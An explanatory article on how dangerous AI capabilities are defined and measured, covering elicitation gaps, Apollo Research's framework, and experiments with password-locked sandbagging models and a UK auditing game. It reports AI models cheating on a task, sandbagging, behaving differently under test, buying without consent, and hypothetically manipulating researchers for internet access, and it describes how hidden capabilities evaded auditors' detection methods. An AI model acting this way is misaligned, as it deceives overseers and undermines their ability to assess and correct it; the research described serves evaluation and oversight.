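# Latent and Executed Capability in Taxonomies of Dangerous AI Capabilities

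## What it means to say a model has a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a pathogen. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, mostly on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with suitable software, operate a computer. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. However, two evaluators may report that a model "has" a capability after seeing very different things, for example if one watched it answer hard questions about viruses and the other watched it attack a test network from start to finish.

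### The 2023 list

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out much of the vocabulary that evaluators still use. Its contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper defines extreme risks as those involving harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangerous-capability evaluations test to what extent a model can cause such harm, and "alignment evaluations" test to what extent it has the propensity to do so. The paper's rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. Under this rule, a finding that a model has such abilities calls for precautions, whatever the model seems inclined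 to do.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and gives each a single description. The division into two columns below is an interpretation.

| Capability | What a written answer could show | What takes a run of actions, or an effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it | Making good decisions inside a breached network while evading its defenders |
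| Deception | Composing a believable lie and predicting its effect | Keeping the lie going; passing as a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Drafting a persuasive narrative | Changing what people believe or do |
| Political strategy | Forecasting world affairs; planning a bid for influence | None: the entry stops at modelling and planning |
| Weapons acquisition | Giving usable instructions | Gaining access to existing weapons; assembling a bioweapon with human help |
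| Long-horizon planning | Drawing up a plan of many dependent steps | Adapting the plan as obstacles appear |
| AI development | Helping developers to work faster | Building new AI systems from scratch |
| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is a model, and which company trained it | Behaving differently under test and in use |
| Self-proliferation | Devising ways to copy itself out | Escaping, earning money, renting computers and running other AI systems |

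The weapons entry is the clearest example of the problem, because a model qualifies if it can either give instructions or assemble the weapon with human assistance, and these are very different achievements. Early tests also mixed the two kinds of capability. Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), cited the Shevlane paper and grouped its tests under the heading "dangerous capabilities". The evaluators tested chemical and biological risk with questions, including over 360 closed-ended ones for chemistry, but they tested self-proliferation by setting autonomous agents to work on difficult tasks, so high scores in chemistry and self-proliferation would have been different kinds of evidence.

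*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) traces the problem to a missing definition. Researchers tend to assume, citing the 2023 list, that a model has a capability if it does well on tasks of a certain type, but they rarely state this assumption. They therefore struggle to tell whether a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, has since offered a more formal definition, discussed in the next section.

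### Latent and executed capability

A *latent capability* is an ability that a model does not show by default but would show after some stated amount of prompting, tooling or training. The amount must be stated because, with enough further training, a model could also learn a new ability. Shevlane and colleagues used the word "latent" in their 2023 paper. They wanted evaluators to bring out latent capabilities by rewording prompts or by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). They also warned of "capability overhang", abilities that nobody has noticed yet. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to write out its reasoning.

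An *executed capability* is one the model has shown by taking actions to complete the task, in a test environment or in the world. "Latent" and "executed" are working labels, not opposites. A latent capability can become an executed one once somebody writes better software for the model to act through.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what the model could do with more effort from the testers. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw out the model's best performance, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts, fine-tuning, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model memory and lets it act in repeated steps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting one class of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded 5% of the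 time. With a new scaffold, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but incomplete reporting of elicitation is still a problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation applies only to one test configuration, and that such claims are typical. It also cites work by METR, an American evaluation organisation, in which better elicitation on certain tasks made a larger difference than switching to another version of the model.

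The *execution gap* is the difference between knowing or performing the parts of a task and completing the whole task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated it with a harmless exercise. They distinguish knowledge of how to do each kind of step, planning (choosing and ordering the steps) and execution (carrying them out), and they give the model the first two. The model gets a dictionary that pairs short words with numbers. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its runs entirely right.

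The decline came partly from the growing length of the text the model had to keep in view and partly from the model's own mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the further accuracy dropped at turn 100. Models that reason at length before they answer mostly did not show this second effect. GPT-5 in its thinking mode carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for the next best model. So the gap can shrink a great deal from one generation of models to the next, though *LEAD* (2026) still describes accuracy falling quickly over long sequences of simple steps.

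Poor execution may not explain every failure either. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes failures to short-sighted choices early in a task, from which agents rarely recover. The dictionary exercise cannot test this explanation because its designers supplied the plan. When a model must find its own plan, it can fail at planning or at execution, and a count of failed runs does not distinguish the two.

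Whether a model acts on an ability also depends on its *propensity*, which is how readily it uses the ability when it has the chance. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, call the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do the most fundamental distinction in AI evaluation. They show that a test can easily confuse the two, since a model may give more truthful answers because it has become more honest or simply because it knows more. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 scientists and officials, treats propensity as necessary for judging how likely a capability is to cause harm.

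An *affordance* is a resource or form of access that lets a system act, such as tools, money or an internet connection. Evaluators can deliberately vary a system's affordances, from almost none to everything that might help. The people using the system also bring resources of their own. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes this as a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs, such as expertise, money, materials or a laboratory, and AI adds some of the missing ones. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so its explanation matters far more to a state with a nuclear industry than to a private person. On this view, a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on someone's path to harm.

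### Why success and failure are not equal evidence

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call a lower bound. But a test task is a stand-in for a real one, and performance may not carry over. The success also has to be genuine. Grey and Segerie mention an agent built on OpenAI's o1 that cheated on a research-engineering task, so the evaluators could not tell from that run whether it could do the work.

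Failure proves much less than success, most simply because it can be due to chance. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be about one in four. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the approximation that, after *n* tries without a success, the true rate could be as high as roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so even 128 straight failures allow a rate of 2.3%. More tries lower that limit but don't fix a bad prompt or a missing tool, and Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. A model that narrowly fails every component of a task might succeed after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt.

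They do allow that a test could set an upper limit in one case, human misuse of a model that already exists. Evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. If they search every route to harm, draw out the model's abilities better than any attacker would, and still fail, they may conclude that the model adds nothing to the risk of misuse. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without refusal training or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leak or are published by the developer. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but it is hard to know whether they can outdo a state, since states keep their best capabilities secret.

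Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of these conditions, and the *Singapore Consensus* likewise stated a year later that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. The argument fails altogether for a model that acts on its own, because the model may use its abilities better than any tester has. It may also sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

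*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound. The bound covers particular models, one measure of risk and one deployment setting, and evaluators reach it by testing a similar "proxy" task and extrapolating from the result. This conflicts less than it seems to with Barnett and Thiergart, who deny that an evaluation can set a limit on the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it. Their objection still applies to the extrapolation, where the evaluator has to assume that nobody in that setting will do much better than the testers did. Some developers accept a version of this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that elicitation should match the resources of the attackers it has in mind, but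 marks the company down for saying too little about what those resources are.

### An invented example

Suppose that evaluators test a model on some dangerous ten-step task and get four results. All of the numbers are made up.

- The model answers 90% of expert questions on the subject correctly.
- It refuses 95% of dangerous requests.
- It completes each of the ten steps, tested separately, in 9 of 10 tries.
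- It completes the whole task in 1 run of 10.

The first number measures written knowledge, with no tools or consequences involved. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) points out that the same average pass rate can describe a model that always solves nine problems and never solves the tenth, or one that solves all ten but only on some attempts. If the task depends on the one fact the model never gets right, 90% overstates the model's capability.

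The 95% reflects both the model's propensity and its safeguards, which are the refusal training and filters that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. Evaluators often test this in text alone. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan gave the model 100 cyber scenarios, 54 malicious and 46 dual-use, and graded how usable its answers were. This is a good test of willingness to help, but it cannot show whether the model would have carried out an attack itself. It would be wrong to score each refusal as a failure of ability.

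The third number comes from component tests. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one error makes the run fail, then a task of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. Here that is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. The evaluators saw 10% of full runs succeed, a rate that would require the average step to succeed only about 79% of the time.

The shortfall has several possible causes. In a component test the model usually starts each step from a correct position, while in a full run it has to continue from its own errors. It may plan badly too. The evaluators may also have been unlucky. If they made only ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 35% would succeed at most once about 9% of the time. Evaluators should not expect the simple formula to hold in general. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*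 (2025), proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. He later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, the reverse of what happened in the dictionary exercise. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates across different tasks cannot show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are better evidence.

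Only the fourth number measures executed capability, and it understates the chance of success over repeated tries. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which for this model is 65% after ten tries and 90% after twenty-two. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the success rate per attempt exceeds a threshold between 0.1% and 1%. The model clearly has the capability by that standard. The standard fits an attacker who can fail unnoticed, but an attacker whose first failure raises the alarm has only a 10% chance of success.

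Which number matters most therefore depends on who is using the model and how. The 9 in 10 figure matters most to an expert who can repair a failed step by hand, because the model doesn't have to complete the whole task alone. If someone leaves the model to run unattended, the relevant figure is 1 in 10. Someone who steals the weights may be able to train the refusals away, in which case the 95% refusal rate offers little protection. The other three figures could all rise with better elicitation.

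## Apollo Research's framework: ability, access and behaviour

How much an attacker could do with the model in that example depended on the model's skill, its willingness to help and the tools around it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, calls these capabilities, propensities and affordances, respectively. Apollo Research published the paper in November 2023 as a guide for regulators and auditors. It traces an AI system's effects on the world back to the system's behaviour, which depends on all three factors. Capabilities and propensities depend on the algorithms the model learned in training, which depend in turn on the computing power and data used. Developers' decisions about security and release largely determine the affordances.

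### Three kinds of capability

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability by how much access each one assumes.

- **Absolute capabilities** are the behaviours a system could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances". A trained model that nobody has loaded from storage is still absolutely capable of acting as a chatbot.
- **Contextual capabilities** are the behaviours it could exhibit "right now given its current set of available affordances". A model without an internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web, even if it would know how.
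- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever becomes possible with "all the affordances the system could eventually make available" from its present position. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a browser it could find an online calculator.

Behaviour is what the system actually does and the circumstances in which it does it, such as the kind of prompt it was given. Only behaviour counts as executed capability in the sense used here. A latent capability could be missing from behaviour because the system lacks either access or inclination. The paper's example of missing inclination is GPT-3.5, which usually refused to produce offensive content but produced it when users "jailbroke" it with prompts that got around its refusal training.

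The line between contextual and reachable capabilities is hard to draw. GPT-4 with a browser is already online, so one could also say that it can add six-digit numbers now, in a few more steps than usual. Almost any task an agent performs involves opening files or websites that it didn't start with, and an evaluator has to decide which of these steps count as gaining new access. The distinction is most useful when a real obstacle blocks access, such as a password, a payment or a person the system would have to persuade.

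### One model with three levels of access

Suppose a model has learned enough to run a phishing campaign, which involves writing fraudulent emails, tailoring them to each recipient and sending them. This example shows which category changes as the model gains access.

A model with no tools can only return text to the person typing. Its contextual capabilities include writing the emails and writing a program to tailor them, but not running the program. Its absolute capabilities already include the whole campaign. Its reachable capabilities depend on how well it can influence the user. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a single terminal. This system has few contextual capabilities but many reachable ones, because it can manipulate the researchers at the other end into giving it internet access.

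Giving the model a code interpreter, but no internet connection, lets it run its program and correct the errors, so its contextual capabilities grow, and its reachable capabilities grow with them. Its absolute capabilities stay the same because they are defined assuming access to every possible tool. But developers usually supply a tool along with instructions for using it, and Sharkey and colleagues define an AI system to include the model's weights, its prompts and any database it consults. A model with no skill in cyber-offence might gain some from a manual placed in its prompt, and they count this as a change in the system's absolute capabilities. Evaluators who want to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the manual need to add them one at a time.

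Giving the model internet access and a budget makes sending the emails a contextual capability. The set of reachable capabilities probably grows more, since money can buy computing power, online services or a person's labour. An evaluator who assessed each resource separately would miss part of this growth, because a budget is useless to a model that cannot reach a seller. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) makes the general point that a diagram cannot represent two capabilities jointly producing a third if each arrow means that one capability is enough to make another available.

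The model might refuse to take part at any of these levels. The framework treats refusal as a matter of propensity, which need not change when the model's tools change, though in practice it may. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, cite research in which agents built on language models were more prone to unsafe behaviour than the underlying models.

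Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as "orthogonal", meaning that either can increase while the other stays the same. During ordinary training on a fixed body of text, a model's absolute capabilities may rise a great deal while all it can do in the world is predict the next piece of text. They therefore want auditors to review any proposal to expand a system's affordances, including a release to more users, even if the model hasn't changed. They also acknowledge that capability and access could rise together, because highly capable systems are more attractive to thieves and might be better at escaping.

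The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for something that depends on the agent as well as the environment. As *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains, a chair affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. In Gibson's sense, an internet connection affords nothing to a model that can't operate a browser. Apollo's usage, which separates affordances from ability, is more convenient for a regulator, who can list a system's connections without first finding out how well it uses them.

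### What it means for a model to try

All three of Apollo's definitions rely on what a system "could" do. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin analyse this word in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They adapt the old idea that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. On their account, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing each word of the output, and most of the surrounding software. They count only the weights and architecture as the model itself.

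Harding and Sharadin's account differs from Apollo's in how it treats prompts. If a few worked examples in the prompt enable a model to solve a problem, Sharkey and colleagues would say that the system has gained an absolute capability, while Harding and Sharadin would say that the model already had the ability and the examples were a better way of eliciting it. But once the software becomes complex enough, for instance by chaining together many calls to a model, Harding and Sharadin would treat the whole as a new model.

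Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task, even an unsuccessful one, if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. This definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. Under the behavioural test they propose, the output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task and stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, and keep it if "plus" replaces "+". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gets the sum right but fails the test, since it would give the same answer to 24 + 34.

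The test is meant to exclude successes achieved for the wrong reason. For example, BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from others, largely by accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its score fell when researchers tested it on examples they had written to make this shortcut fail. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its score on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

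To evaluate a model on this account, testers first decide what would count as doing the task. They then give the model many queries under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and check how often the rest succeeded. Reliable success under any one set of conditions is enough. A benchmark score can be evidence, but it isn't part of the definition. Evidence from inside the model can also count, such as evidence that it represents the properties of the input that the task depends on. Apollo Research acknowledges that the behavioural test has gaps. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input changes the task, so testers may find no change that is irrelevant to the task.

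Apollo Research's framework sets no minimum success rate. The required reliability depends on the capability. For hate speech, for example, an evaluator may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation.

### Refusals, rare successes and fine-tuning

When a model refuses a task, the testers discard the trial, because a refusal is not an attempt. Refusal training makes the model try less often, but Harding and Sharadin think that for most capabilities it leaves the success rate among genuine attempts unchanged. They point out that a small amount of further training can undo this training and that suitable prompts get around it. On their view, the model usually keeps the ability. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found a harmless example of unexpressed ability. Three models did not offer "non-causal" solutions to problems by default, but produced them in 80–87% of trials when explicitly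 asked. The evidence is modest, because each model had only 30 such trials and the study did not register its method in advance, a step Harding and Sharadin recommend for any test of trying.

Perfect refusal training would be a problem for the conditional account. If no prompt could ever make a model attempt to write hate speech, it would seem natural to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment, under which a model is able to do something only if some action practically available to it would bring about success. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. This fixes the counterexample but makes ability depend partly on inclination, when the account was supposed to keep the two separate.

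A model that genuinely tries a thousand times and succeeds once is not reliable under those conditions. It lacks the ability unless it does better under other conditions or the harm is so serious that a single success matters. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items, and warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failure. The same caution applies to inferring an ability from one success.

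The answer may be different if the model refused 999 times and succeeded on its only attempt. Its record is then perfect, but a model with a 5% success rate would produce the same record one time in twenty. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when discarding the refusals leaves so few attempts.

A model that always tries and rarely succeeds can still be useful to someone who can run it thousands of times and check its answers easily. Whether the model has the ability then depends on whether the checking software counts as a background condition or as part of a new model, and this account treats such choices as largely conventional. It clearly rules out a program that outputs words at random. Such a program would also produce a correct answer eventually, but its output does not respond to the question.

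When a model succeeds at a task only after fine-tuning, Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success does not directly show that the original had the ability. They do accept it as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, and they suggest that the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. However, Sharkey and colleagues cite a method of further training that greatly improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original computing power, and they treat such gains as potential additions to what the system can do. Fine-tuning that takes little computing power could therefore be either eliciting an existing ability or teaching a new one. Researchers have tried to find the boundary between the two through experiments on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

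### Two later definitions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform "under ideal conditions", when it is "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced". The Playbook attributes this definition to the 2023 framework, but the earlier definition assumed ideal access for a system with a given prompt, while this one assumes the best prompt too. The Playbook also changes the meaning of propensity to what a system tends to do in real deployment, with its safety mechanisms in place. A filter that blocks dangerous output would therefore lower the system's propensity, whereas the 2023 paper treated filters as limits on affordances.

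After defining capability, Stix and colleagues advise policymakers not to rely on it yet. Their subject is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would make this possible (for example, whether a system would have to copy itself), at what level each becomes dangerous, and how to assess several together. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting the setting in which a system is used, its affordances and its permissions, all of which people can already control.

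A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. An agent may have the technical access to read a social media site but no permission to post there. A permission that software enforces limits what the system can do, but one that exists only as an instruction works only if the system follows it. The Playbook gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent whose contextual capabilities included making purchases online. OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before buying, but when a user asked it only to find the cheapest option, it bought the item without asking.

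In their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, Khoo and colleagues at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singaporean university define capabilities much more narrowly, as the actions a system can "autonomously execute over the tools and resources it has access to". This is close to Apollo's contextual capability. They call affordances the complement of capabilities and, unusually, count the language model itself as an affordance, along with its tools, instructions and memory. Their 13 capabilities include planning, code execution and business transactions. In the phishing example, the code interpreter would add code execution, and the internet connection and budget would add internet access and business transactions.

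The method is meant to help organisations choose controls. In one of two invented cases, a research assistant that plans, converses and searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 are serious enough to require controls. In the other, an agent that builds and launches web applications has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 require controls, partly because the company in that example is more cautious. The method is quick because developers can declare a system's capabilities on a form, but the form doesn't record how skilled the system is. Two agents with the same tools would get the same list even if one was far better at finding flaws in software.

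The table applies each definition to three changes that a developer might make to the same system.

| Definition | Adding a code interpreter | Adding worked examples to the prompt | Training the model to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues, absolute capability | No change | Can add capability | Lowers propensity; may also change capability |
| Harding and Sharadin | No change, unless the software amounts to a new model | No change; may make the model try | Usually no change |
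| Stix and colleagues | No change | No change | Lowers propensity |
| Khoo and colleagues | Adds code execution | No change | No change |

### Whether "absolute" capability has a limit

The phrase "any hypothetical set of available affordances" sets no obvious limit on which affordances count. If a calculator can bring six-digit addition within GPT-4's capabilities, then access to a stronger model or a team of specialists could bring almost anything within the capabilities of a system that can ask for help. Most modern chatbots would then have much the same absolute capabilities, and evaluators could not use the term to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Stix and colleagues state that a system's capabilities have "some absolute limit" and that its affordances partly determine how close the system gets to that limit. This is plausible for fixed weights with a fixed set of tools.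 But to find the limit, an evaluator would have to know that no better elicitation exists, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no principled way to know this.

Absolute capability is also hard to measure. Failed tests cannot rule it out, as Sharkey and colleagues concede, and even a positive score needs interpretation. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, gives a simple model of a test score:

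φ = θ + s(x) + ε

Here φ is the score, θ is the ability, s(x) is a shift caused by the wording of question x, and ε is random error. The evaluator sees only the total, so they cannot recover θ without assuming something about the effect of wording, for example that it averages out over natural phrasings of the question. The paper compares four theories of capability and finds that their results are not comparable.

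One reply is to give up the absolute version and measure capability relative to stated conditions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on language models that also process images, shows how to do this for tasks that depend on earlier steps:

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

A model's capability at task X is the probability that it succeeds when the tester puts the task's prerequisites into state *a*. "Natural" capability is the success rate when the tester supplies nothing, "intrinsic" capability is the rate when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps, and "resilience" is the rate when the tester supplies wrong results. If a model does much better with correct results than without them, its weakness is probably in the earlier steps. Testers can measure all three rates, and none depends on what the model might do in unlimited circumstances.

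Evaluators can treat affordances the same way, by naming the tools, budget and human help they assume. They can also give the same resources to a weaker model. If it does just as well, the resources probably explain most of the performance. Harding and Sharadin allow for "deployment-specific" abilities, which the tester assesses by fixing whatever users cannot change and varying the rest. Users of a commercial chatbot usually control only the prompt. A chatbot with a perfect content filter would lack the deployment-specific ability to produce harmful text, but the underlying model would still have the general ability.

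This reply has a weakness, because a relative result holds only while the conditions stay the same. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter and add whatever tools they choose. Apollo's absolute category covers this case, so it is useful as a warning even though nobody can measure it. Sharkey and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually be able to read a model's abilities from its internal structure. They could then conclude, for instance, that a model with no knowledge of dangerous pathogens could not explain how to make a biological weapon. Sharkey and colleagues judged the methods of 2023 inadequate for such claims. By their definition of a system, the conclusion would also hold only until somebody put the missing knowledge into the model's prompt.

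## Hidden-capability experiments: password-locked models and the UK auditing game

Sandbagging is hard to identify because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, evaluators have to measure it against a level of capability that they may not know. Some researchers avoid this problem by hiding the ability themselves. They train a model to do well under a secret condition and badly otherwise, and measure its performance in both cases. Then they test how much of the ability someone can recover without the secret. Researchers call these deliberately flawed models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

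Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score the recovery like this:

R = (A<sub>after</sub> − A<sub>hidden</sub>) / (A<sub>full</sub> − A<sub>hidden</sub>)

A<sub>hidden</sub> is the model's accuracy while the ability is hidden, A<sub>full</sub> is its accuracy under the secret condition, and A<sub>after</sub> is its accuracy after elicitation without the secret. If these are 20%, 60% and 50%, then R is 0.75, so elicitation recovered three quarters of the hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) also uses A<sub>hidden</sub> and A<sub>full</sub> as reference levels, and scores recovery only on questions not used in the elicitation, so memorised answers don't count.

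### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, asked when fine-tuning brings out a capability that prompting does not. In their terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* a capability if some "reasonable" prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. For a translation task, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. A capability that the model possesses is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out, so a capability can be hidden from an auditor but known to the developer.

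To hide an ability, Greenblatt and colleagues started with a strong model and a much weaker one. For programming, these were Deepseek-7B-Coder and Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many weights. They trained the strong model to do the task as well as it could, trained the weak one to make a serious attempt, and collected answers from both. They then trained a fresh copy of the strong model to imitate the strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, an innocuous sentence, and the weak model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. They did the same for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

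They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, first by fine-tuning the locked model on good answers from another source, such as GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because one letter contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. With enough demonstrations, the locked models came close to their performance with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. The strong model had learned that task partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers, and training on reference explanations did not produce equally good ones.

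Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the model's capabilities in the others, even when the researchers had given each area its own password.

Poor demonstrations were less effective, no matter how many the researchers used. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

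Evaluators who can recognise good answers but can't write them can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the researchers trained the locked model on the best 64 of the 640 answers it produced each round, for up to 50 rounds. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model already succeeded sometimes. Recovery was much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that the researchers had few correct solutions to reward. A model that had learned to produce random text without the password didn't recover at all.

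An ability that researchers have hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover, because fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models on an artificial task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the number of demonstrations was still small.

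### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could discover this without being told. The project was a collaboration between FAR.AI, a research organisation, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The tasks included reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. On at least one task, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it. A benign model could not score more than five points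 below the model it came from, but the red team could give it odd behaviors to mislead the blue team. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be benign.

The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when they could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when they could train them. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and give readable evidence for each accusation.

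| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger: Llama 3.3 70B, imitating the 8B model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger: Llama 3.3 70B, underperforming only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes changed language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
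| Yew | Benign: the 8B model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team therefore classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Some of these probabilities are probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confident answers. Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the blue team was most suspicious of its results on reasoning puzzles, where Oak had no hidden capability. The team declared Cedar the only model fit for deployment.

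**Reading transcripts.** Investigators and AI agents looked through the models' answers for implausible mistakes. This had worked fairly well in a practice game, where one sandbagger, trained on examples from a model told to underperform, sometimes made obviously intentional errors. Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and its mistakes looked genuine. The benign models, however, drew suspicion. An AI agent found it suspicious that Baobab scored almost exactly half (49.9%) on the science questions. The blue team also distrusted Yew because they expected a larger model to do better, but Yew was just their trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing.

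The blue team gave each model worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for unexpected improvements. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by eight points, but the blue team found no principled way to distinguish this gain from the many false alarms.

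The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, which made them arguably the best method of the first phase. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they failed on Oak. The team could not tell how far to trust the readings and mostly set them aside. After the game, they tried another method, which looks for recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. On the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the most active concept during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

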